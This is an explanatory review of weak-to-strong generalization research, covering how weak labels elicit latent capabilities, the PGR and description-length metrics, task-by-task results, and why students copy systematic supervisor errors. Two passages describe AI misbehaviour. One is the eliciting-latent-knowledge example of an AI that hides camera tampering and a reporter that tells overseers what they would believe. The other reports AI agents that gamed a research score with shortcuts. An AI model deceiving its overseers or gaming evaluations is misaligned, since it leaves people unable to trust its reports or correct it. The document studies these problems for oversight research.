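# Which Capabilities Weak Supervision Can Draw Out of a Strong AI Model, and Under What Conditions

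## What does it mean to draw out a capability with weak supervision, and how is success measured?

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word across very large collections of text. A second, much smaller stage then trains them to use that knowledge to give useful answers. In this stage, a supervisor, which can be a person or another model, supplies example answers or judges the model's own. Supervision is weak when the supervisor is less capable than the model, and its examples or judgments are therefore wrong, incomplete, scarce or limited to easy cases. AI safety researchers study weak supervision because they expect models to do more and more work that people cannot check reliably.

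Suppose a developer hires a grader to mark several thousand mathematical proofs as sound or flawed, then trains a model on those marks to do the same job. The grader misses gaps in some proofs and marks them as sound. The model has read far more mathematics than the grader and could spot some of these gaps. After training, it may repeat the grader's mistakes, or it may apply its own better judgement.

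The case is realistic up to a point. Human graders can disagree about whether a proof is sound. When several graders independently marked the same 18 questions for *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether an attempt contained incorrect logic. Models have also become respectable graders. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) closely matched expert marks and showed some ability to catch nuances that human graders might overlook, although it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and penalized unusual but correct proofs. For *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 proofs on which model judges and a human grader had disagreed, without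 showing it either verdict. It agreed with the model judges 45% of the time. This suggests that many of the disagreements were not plain mistakes by the model judges, although another model's opinion does not prove the human grader wrong.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular task. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "sound" for a proof. A reward is a score for an answer the model produced, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read an answer off the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process a text. Probing leaves the model unchanged.

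### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it something new or by eliciting a capability, which means getting the model to use knowledge or skill it already has. A supervisor who cannot recognise a subtle gap in a proof cannot teach a model to recognise one. At best, the supervisor's labels indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task calls for. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hoped labels would work this way in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for most later experiments. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.

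Accuracy alone cannot tell the two apart. A model with a hidden skill and a model without it can start from the same score and finish at the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore propose to measure how much information the training data had to supply. Their unit is the bit. A model guessing blindly between two labels needs 1 bit to be told the right one, and a model that confidently expects the right label needs almost none. Excess description length (EDL) compares that cost for each training label, taken just before the model trains on it, with the average cost of a new label once training is over:

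EDL = (cost of label 1 − final cost) + (cost of label 2 − final cost) + … + (cost of label n − final cost)

On a yes/no task, a model that starts out guessing has a loss of 1 bit per label. If the loss drops to 0.2 bits after 5 examples, the EDL is 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. If it drops only after 5,000 examples, the EDL is 4,000 bits, although the two finished models are equally accurate. The first case looks like elicitation and the second like teaching. Random labels give an EDL of about zero because no model can learn anything general from them.

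A handful of examples can be enough to draw out a capability because the model already has it and only needs to learn which kind of response the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One example shows the model which kind to give, and it could already do the arithmetic. In the experiments in *Bits That Count*, which cover arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions among other tasks, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example sufficed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* looks instead at how many of the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, need adjusting. Adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which leave very little room to store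 a new skill, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

Drawing out a capability becomes harder to distinguish from teaching one as the training set grows. Ten labels can hardly teach anything, so a large improvement after ten labels must come mostly from what the model already had. Tens of thousands of labels can teach a new skill, and the final score does not show whether they did. Burns and colleagues, for instance, trained their student models on 50,000 chess puzzles. The base models' pretraining data had included many recorded games, so a good result could reflect ability gained from pretraining, from the puzzles, or from both. Even with a small training set, a model's quick early gains may come merely from learning the expected format, such as "The answer is X".

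What counts as a small number of labels also depends on the model. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) found that between 256 and 1,024 correct labels drew out most of what Llama 3 70B knew on a broad multiple-choice exam, but did not reliably do so for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

### The standard experiment

Burns and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if people supervised models far more capable than themselves. No such models were available to test, so they put a small model in the place of the human. The experiment has three runs:

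1. **Weak supervisor.** Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels for part of a dataset. The small model then labels the rest, and gets some of it wrong.
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a much larger base model on the small model's labels, with no indication of which ones are wrong.
3. **Strong ceiling.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels.

All three models then take the same test, on questions that none of them saw in training, and the researchers grade their answers against the correct ones. Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They converted the language datasets to yes/no questions and balanced them so that guessing scores 50%. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing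 power in pretraining as the smallest.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student does better than the supervisor whose labels it trained on. Burns and colleagues saw this in almost every setting, though the margins varied widely across tasks. This is surprising because the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

The experimenters have the correct answers but withhold them from the student. Having the answers lets them measure the result, but it is also the main way the experiment is artificial. Someone training a model on questions that no human can answer would have no ceiling to compare with. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, concludes that even a student that generalizes well needs to be checked against some signal more trustworthy than ordinary human supervision.

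### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for the experiment is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60% on the test, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 10 / 20 = 0.5. The student has closed half the gap between its supervisor's score and its own estimated best. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's errors.

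Dividing by the gap lets researchers compare tasks of different difficulty, but it causes trouble when the gap is small:

| Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 71% | 80% | 0.55 |
| 78% | 79% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 78% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 78% | 77% | 80% | −0.50 |

One extra point for the student raises PGR by 0.05 when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is 20 points, and by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone, so with a 2-point gap PGR mostly reflects noise. If the weak supervisor scores above the ceiling, the denominator is negative, and a student that scores below its supervisor can get a positive PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid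 in such cases and leaves the entries blank.

EleutherAI had to set aside 4 of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling scores were all nearly perfect. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports plain accuracy in its main results because differences in PGR between weak supervisors were uninformative. A PGR figure is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it.

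PGR also omits some comparisons that matter when deciding how to train a model. One is with the strong model before any fine-tuning. In chess, some of Burns and colleagues' students with very weak supervisors scored below the same model simply prompted for a move, so training had made the model worse, which PGR does not show. Another is with the strong model fine-tuned on the few correct labels available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a separate ratio for this comparison, which divides that model's error by the student's error. If the ratio is below 1, the developer would have done better without the weak supervisor.

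A high PGR also doesn't guarantee that a capability has been elicited. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents try to raise the score, using a pair of models chosen partly for the large gap between them. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning existing methods. On mathematics and coding, however, agents also found ways to score well without using the weak supervisor or the strong model's abilities, such as picking the most common answer to each problem or running the code in question against tests. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company caught and disqualified these entries. When the researchers applied one of the legitimate methods to a production-scale model, performance improved by half a point, which is within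 the noise.

### What the ceiling assumes

Burns and colleagues informally describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows". That is true only if training on correct labels brings out everything the model can do in the test's answer format. In their language tasks, the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so the ceiling there covers only what it could do under that restriction.

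The ceiling also depends on the training method. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels averaged 72%, against 82% for fine-tuning on the same labels. With a supervisor at 60% and a student at 70%, the PGR would be 0.83 with the probe ceiling and 0.45 with the fine-tuning ceiling. So when methods are compared, each needs a ceiling set by the same kind of method. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt containing correctly labelled examples as the ceiling for prompting methods and a probe trained on correct labels as the ceiling for probing methods.

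The estimated ceiling can be too low or too high. It could be too low if fine-tuning fails to draw out some ability, which would make the student look better than it is. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* examines this possibility with models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password. If the correct labels teach the model something new, the ceiling overstates what the model could do beforehand and makes elicitation look worse than it was. Because the ceiling is an estimate and not a hard limit, students can even score above it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which concerns models that predict human preferences, students trained with the best weak-supervision method beat the correct-label reference by a tiny margin, 0.11 points on average, when tested on the kind of data they had trained on.

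### The forms weak supervision takes

In the three-run experiment, weak supervision takes the form of wrong labels. These cause more trouble than random errors would, because a weak supervisor tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of question, and a student can learn that pattern.

A supervisor can avoid errors by labelling only easy cases and hoping the model carries the idea over to hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. For example, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to school mathematics problems.

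Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels; the model in effect labels its own training data. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels in which the base model can predict each label from all the others. Marking every answer "true" would satisfy that test, so they add simple consistency rules, such as that two different answers to one problem cannot both be correct. They tried the method on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task on which human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The model reached 80% accuracy both when it learned from correct labels and when it learned only from the labels found by the search.

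In reinforcement learning, the weak supervision comes through the reward. A person or program scores the model's attempts, and training favours whatever scores well, including wrong answers that persuade the scorer. Weak supervision can also come from flawed demonstrations. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) fine-tuned a strong student on a weaker model's flawed worked solutions. It adapted PGR by using the performance of the same student trained with reinforcement learning as the ceiling.

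### The origin of the question

The question of how to find out what a model knows when its supervisor cannot check the answer took its current form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the camera. The system must in some sense know this, or it could not predict the video correctly, but people cannot tell from the video. Knowledge that a model has learned but does not show in its ordinary outputs is called latent.

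The obvious remedy is to train an additional part of the model, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce: a "direct translator", which translates the system's knowledge into human terms, and a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

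If every training label is correct, the two reporters give the same answers on the training data, so training does not favor the honest one. Their answers differ only when tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the answer matters. If some labels are wrong, the simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues made this argument about a hypothetical system. The same problem can be measured in the three-run experiment, where a student that perfectly simulates its supervisor agrees with it on every test question and so has a PGR of exactly 0.

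## On which tasks has it worked well, and on which badly?

Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that training on weak labels worked best on short questions about language and general knowledge, less reliably on chess, and worst on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Later studies with other models have confirmed parts of this ranking and contradicted others.

### The comparison of 2023

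The subjects of the 22 language datasets include reading comprehension, common sense, elementary science, ethical judgement and the sentiment of short texts. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into items that each paired the question with one possible answer, and the model had to judge whether that answer was correct. In chess, the model read the moves leading to a position and had to write the best next move, which is the first move of the puzzle's solution. The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions as the reward when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues used comparisons from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

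Plain fine-tuning on weak labels worked better on the language tasks than on chess or reward modelling. The median PGR across the language datasets was above 0.2 even when the student was many orders of magnitude larger than its supervisor, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. Results varied widely between datasets, and on some of them larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels. In chess, PGR ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even for models close in size. Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a term to the training loss that favours confident answers, and the reward modelling results with extra training on the text of the chats, but no method helped in every setting.

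### How recovery changes as the gap widens

How PGR changes as the student grows matters more than these levels, because the gap between people and the models they will have to supervise may be wider than any the experiment can include. A modest PGR today is encouraging if it rises with the student's size, but if it falls, even a high PGR for two similar models is a poor guide to how well people could supervise much stronger ones.

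On the language tasks, PGR rose with the sizes of both the student and the supervisor. In chess, it rose with the supervisor's size but fell as the student grew. Students of a given weak supervisor there stopped improving beyond a certain size, and may even have got worse, while the ceiling kept rising. In reward modelling, PGR was low whatever the size of the gap between supervisor and student.

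Even a rising trend is weak evidence about much larger models, and Burns and colleagues list reliable extrapolation as an open problem. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a method for training models to behave as people want, found that a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. It also found larger gains in going from 3 to 7 billion parameters than from 1.5 to 3 billion. A larger student can therefore improve results even though a larger gap in size between student and supervisor makes them worse.

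Training made some of the chess students with very weak supervisors worse. PGR can still be positive in such cases because it measures gains from the supervisor's score, not the untrained student's. For example, if the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the untrained student 45%, the trained student 35% and the ceiling model 70%, PGR is (35 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.3, even though training lowered the student's score by 10 points. The games in the models' pretraining data came from fairly strong players and used the same notation as the puzzles, so a prompt was enough to get good moves out of the models. Training on the weak labels then made them play more like a worse player.

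### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

The chess results suggest that a student learns well from a slightly weaker supervisor and badly from a much weaker one, so replacing one large jump between supervisor and student with several small ones may help. In this method, called bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a medium-sized one, which then labels new data for a larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student and used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step.

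Some invented numbers show why this can work. A supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three successively larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct labels. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor with a PGR of 0.05, it reaches 23%. If the smallest model learns from the supervisor and each larger model learns from the one before it, with a PGR of 0.4 at each step, the three reach 28%, 41% and 56%.

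On chess puzzles, accuracy kept rising with model size under bootstrapping, whereas it had levelled off under direct training. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues think this is because performance gap recovered (PGR) on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so several small steps in model size had no advantage over one large step.

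That explanation seems incomplete, because a chain should help even if PGR is the same at every step. With a PGR of 0.5, a supervisor at 60% and ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%, a direct jump reaches 75% and three steps reach 81%. The expected gain is small enough to miss in reward modelling, where each step recovers about a tenth of the gap, but not on the language tasks. One possibility is that an intermediate student copies some of its supervisor's mistakes, which the next student corrects less easily than it would the mistakes of a model trained on correct labels.

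Having a student relabel data for a copy of itself has worked less well than moving up to larger models. EleutherAI had students relabel their own training data, trained fresh copies on the new labels and repeated the process, but saw no consistent improvement. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) found that relabelling lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, because the student's own labels mostly reinforce its existing predictions and are less varied than a different model's labels.

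### Later comparisons across tasks

EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models, though its size varied widely between datasets. EleutherAI also tried several changes to the training, such as discarding labels that strongly contradicted the predictions of a probe on the student's activations, but none helped consistently. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap to the ceiling would come from what the correct labels taught, but the experiment cannot confirm or rule this out.

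Zhou and colleagues studied eight skills, including school mathematics, fact-checking, logical inference and planning, using Qwen1.5 models. One student trained on weak labels for all eight skills did about as well as separate students trained on one skill each. Worsening or removing the labels for one skill hardly affected the others, so good supervision on one task probably won't make up for bad supervision on another.

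With the smallest supervisor, plain training gave an average PGR of about 0.3. A method that trains a second model to pick out the more useful labels, then gives the student an extra round of training on them, raised this to about 0.5. With a supervisor of 32 billion parameters and a student of 72 billion, the method's PGR was still above 0.3.

Recovery varied widely by skill. Across model pairs, with and without the selection method, PGR ranged from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 on SciQ, a set of science questions. The figures above 1 may well be noise, since the gaps between weak and strong models there were small. On questions about time, such as how long an event usually lasts, PGR never rose much above 0.3. It was close to zero on SCAN, where the model must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The smallest model scored close to zero on SCAN even after training on correct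 labels, so its own labels could hardly convey what the task was.

Wen and colleagues compared three tasks, each with two possible answers: choosing the better chat reply, checking solutions to mathematics problems, and checking code. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. They tried to prevent models from succeeding by remembering pretraining data or exploiting shortcuts. In the code dataset, for example, right and wrong solutions were equally common at every level of difficulty. Most of the existing methods they tuned by hand reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

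The methods that AI agents developed on the chat task worked better on mathematics than on code. Anthropic reports that the best one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on code. The second method relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much poorer on code. A similar weakness probably explains the disappointing trial on a production model. Wen and colleagues had the base model choose between two replies by answering with a single letter, and its preferences were too slight to correct the weak labels. They suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

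Weak supervision has also had some success on tasks that take many steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) covers three interactive tasks, including ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. Students trained on a weaker model's sequences of actions consistently outperformed that model, but recovered at most 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. They did better when a search algorithm combined the best steps from the weak model's attempts.

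### Training only on labels that are probably right

Poor recovery might simply be due to the wrong labels, in which case leaving most of them out should help. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, test this as follows:

1. The supervisor answers questions whose correct answers are known, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They train a small network, the trust function, to predict these marks from the supervisor's activations at the end of its answer.
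3. The supervisor answers new questions, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The known answers can come from a different dataset than the target questions, which matters if nobody can label those. For general knowledge, the researchers trained the trust function on one broad multiple-choice exam and applied it to five other question sets. For mathematics, they trained it on one collection of problems, applied it to another, and tested the students on AIME, a difficult American competition. For chess, all the puzzles came from one collection. The trust function became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

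The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the model pairs. Within each row, all the trained students had the same number of examples.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
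| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not use PGR. Their measure, which they call recovery, starts from the untrained student instead of the supervisor:

Recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student with correct labels − untrained student)

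The conclusion can change depending on whether gains are measured from the supervisor's score, as in PGR, or from the student's score before training, as in recovery. For OLMo2 on general knowledge with random weak labels, PGR is (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83, which looks like a success, but recovery is (74.7 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8) = 0.12. The student already scored 73.8 before training, compared with its supervisor's 43.1, and the weak labels added only 0.9 points.

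The trend with student size also depends on the measure. Between the OLMo2 students with 7 and 13 billion parameters, recovery from random weak labels falls from 0.48 to 0.12, while PGR falls only from 0.85 to 0.83. In the Qwen3 family, neither measure declines steadily on these questions. The rising trend Burns and colleagues found on language tasks may therefore not hold for every model family.

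Filtering helped most where random weak labels had done worst. On general knowledge, it raised the larger OLMo2 student's recovery from 0.12 to 0.96. In mathematics, it raised recovery from 0.73 to 0.93 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 0.84 to 0.91 for an 8-billion-parameter one, though about 31% of the selected labels were still wrong. The mathematics students were trained with reinforcement learning, which can raise scores even when the rewards are spurious, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

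In chess, the largest Qwen3 student scored 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. A small part of this advantage arose because the answer key lists only one best move, and the supervisor sometimes found another that was as good or better. When the researchers replaced the 4.7% of trusted labels that disagreed with the key, the score fell only to 43.6%. Most of the advantage must therefore have come from which puzzles the trust function selected. It favoured easier ones, but difficulty alone does not explain the advantage, because a random set of equally easy puzzles did not help the larger students.

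The trust function also made bootstrapping more useful. In a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the final student reached 48.2% with trusted labels, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. With unfiltered labels, the chain improved the score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. This fits the idea that mistakes passed from one student to the next limit what a chain can achieve.

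These results rely on correct labels, even though the student never sees them. In chess, a developer with enough labelled puzzles to train the trust function could also have trained the student on them. The general-knowledge and mathematics experiments are closer to the case where a supervisor cannot label the questions that matter.

### What separates the good results from the bad

The next table orders the tasks roughly by PGR. Unless noted, the figures are for plain training on weak labels. The figures for Uzunoğlu and colleagues are calculated from the accuracies above. Models and training methods differ between studies, so comparisons within a study are more reliable.

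| Task | Study and models | Form of answer | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3 | Choose an option | 0.97 |
| Chess puzzles | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3 | Write a move | 0.95 |
| Competition maths | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3 | Write a solution | 0.94 |
| General knowledge | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, OLMo2 | Choose an option | 0.83 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | Zhou and colleagues, Qwen1.5 | Short answer | 0.6 to 1.4, with and without selection |
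| 22 language tasks | Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 family | Yes or no | Above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Uzunoğlu and colleagues, OLMo2 | Write a move | 0.38 |
| Chess puzzles | Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 family | Write a move | About 0 to above 0.4 |
| Questions about time | Zhou and colleagues, Qwen1.5 | Short answer | Up to about 0.3, with and without selection |
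| Chat preferences, checking maths, checking code | Wen and colleagues, Qwen | One of two answers | Around 0.2 |
| Chat preferences | Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 family | One of two replies | About 0.1 |
| Commands to actions (SCAN) | Zhou and colleagues, Qwen1.5 | Write a sequence | About 0, with and without selection |

Subjectivity may make a task harder, but it does not explain the ranking of tasks. Chat preferences sit near the bottom, and people often disagree about which reply is better. But most of the methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand did about as badly at checking mathematics and code, where there is a right answer. The agents' best method even did better on chat (0.97) than on code (0.47), though the agents had developed it on chat. Several of the 22 language datasets also concern ethical judgements.

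**Exposure in pretraining** fits the table somewhat better. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ, whereas SCAN uses an artificial command language. Yet a model can do well even if its pretraining data didn't include the answers. In another experiment, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much better vision model that had been pretrained on unlabeled images, and that model did significantly better than AlexNet. Exposure is also not enough, since the GPT-4-family models had been trained on many chess games and some of them still got worse with weak labels.

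The form of the answer doesn't explain why some tasks rank above others. Burns and colleagues got both their best and worst results on tasks with two possible answers, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues got PGRs of 0.95 and 0.38 on the same chess task with different models. The form can still limit an individual result, as single-letter answers did in the production trial. Early stopping doesn't explain the ranking either. Burns and colleagues used it on the language tasks but not in reward modelling, where even stopping at the best possible moment, which requires the correct answers, would have raised PGR by only about 5 percentage points.

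PGR tends to be high when the untrained student is already far more accurate than its supervisor, but this is partly due to how PGR is calculated and does not predict whether training will help. On general knowledge, OLMo2-13B started at 73.8% and gained 0.9 points from random weak labels, while Qwen3-4B started at 72.0% and gained 6.5 points. The Qwen3 supervisor was more accurate here, which may account for some of the difference. In chess, however, the Qwen3 supervisor was much less accurate than the OLMo2 one (6.9% against 28.5%), yet its largest student came much closer to the score from correct labels. A supervisor's error rate is therefore not enough to predict the result. The particular mistakes it makes, and how easily the student can learn them, probably matter too.

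## Why does the student not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes?

With unlimited data and enough capacity, training on weak labels would make the student a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues trained their students on limited data, for one to five passes, and the students fell well short of perfect agreement with their supervisors. As EleutherAI points out, a student can therefore beat its supervisor only if it does not become too good at predicting the weak labels.

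To copy its supervisor fully, a student has to learn both what the task is and when the supervisor gets it wrong. It can do this only if the mistakes follow a pattern it can detect.

### A hundred labels with twenty errors

Suppose a grader marks 100 proofs as sound or flawed and gets 20 wrong. The student can already tell sound proofs from flawed ones, but it has not yet learned that the labels refer to soundness.

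Suppose the grader's attention lapses at random. Nothing about a proof then predicts whether its label is wrong, so the student can match the 20 wrong labels only by memorising them one by one, which doesn't help it on new proofs. The 80 correct labels consistently train it to judge soundness, while the effects of the 20 wrong ones largely cancel out.

In another version, the grader skims long proofs and marks them all as sound. Of the 40 long proofs, 20 are flawed, and these account for all the grader's errors. A simple rule now fits every label: call a proof sound if it is long, and otherwise judge it properly.

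| | Random errors | Every long proof marked sound |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by judging soundness alone | 80 | 80 |
| Labels matched by the best general rule | 80 | 100 |
| Accuracy of that rule on new proofs | 100% | 80% |
| PGR, if the ceiling is 100% | 1 | 0 |

The training loss shows why the student would pick up the grader's habit. A student that judges only soundness does best by giving its own verdict a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.72 bits per label. It cannot do better on new labels if the grader's errors are random, but with the skimming grader it can reduce the loss to zero by learning the exception for long proofs.

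Real supervisors fall somewhere between these cases. Their mistakes follow a pattern, but it may be too complicated for the student to learn from the data it gets. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, but pretraining has given the student a stronger prior on the truth. More labels can eventually overcome that prior.

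### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by holding label accuracy fixed and changing only the kind of error. In the cleanest version, the supervisor and student were both linear probes trained on a mid-sized model's activations for science questions from SciQ. The supervisor could use only some of the numbers in each activation. The student could use all of those and more, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

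Students in this setting did little better than their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping the accuracy the same, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. The researchers also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student then scored about as well as that supervisor had without the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

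They also fine-tuned whole models on several language datasets. For each dataset, they made sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model's, but put the errors in different places: on random examples, on the longest or shortest inputs, or on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. The results varied widely. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest inputs, a rule about as simple as the skimming grader's, students began to copy them much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors.

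Experiments outside the three-run setup are mostly consistent with this. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models trained on numerical answers still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct ones, because random numbers rarely match one another and the correct answer remains the only consistent signal. Models trained on their own earlier outputs did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy.

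Predictable errors are sometimes less harmful than random ones, though. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares the labels that a vision-language model gave to medical images with correct labels corrupted at random to the same error rate. On two datasets, students trained on the model's labels scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower in AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) than students trained on the randomly corrupted labels. On a set of chest X-rays with 15 classes, they scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher. A model's wrong label can carry information that a random one lacks, for example when it names a condition that looks similar to the right one.

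A supervisor's error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the student. In a theoretical example in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisor's largest mistake. Human mistakes may also be learnable, since *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that they correlate with the text people are labelling.

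### Signs of copying in ordinary training

Students copy some of the errors that real weak models make. Burns and colleagues measured this by counting how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on the test. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10%. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in the language tasks, chess and reward modelling.

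Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. But on a yes/no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Larger students could therefore also copy fewer mistakes because they know more of the answers, even if they would be just as able to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

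Accuracy over the course of training gives more direct evidence of copying. When student and supervisor were close in size, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct answers, usually rose throughout. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished one full pass through the training data. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it must have been learning something general about the supervisor's errors rather than memorising repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting.

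On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, compared with the 5 points in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues also tried a practical alternative that needs no correct answers: they stopped training when accuracy on held-out weak labels was highest. This left students about 10 points below the best possible PGR. A student that is learning its supervisor's mistakes can keep getting better at predicting weak labels while getting worse at the task.

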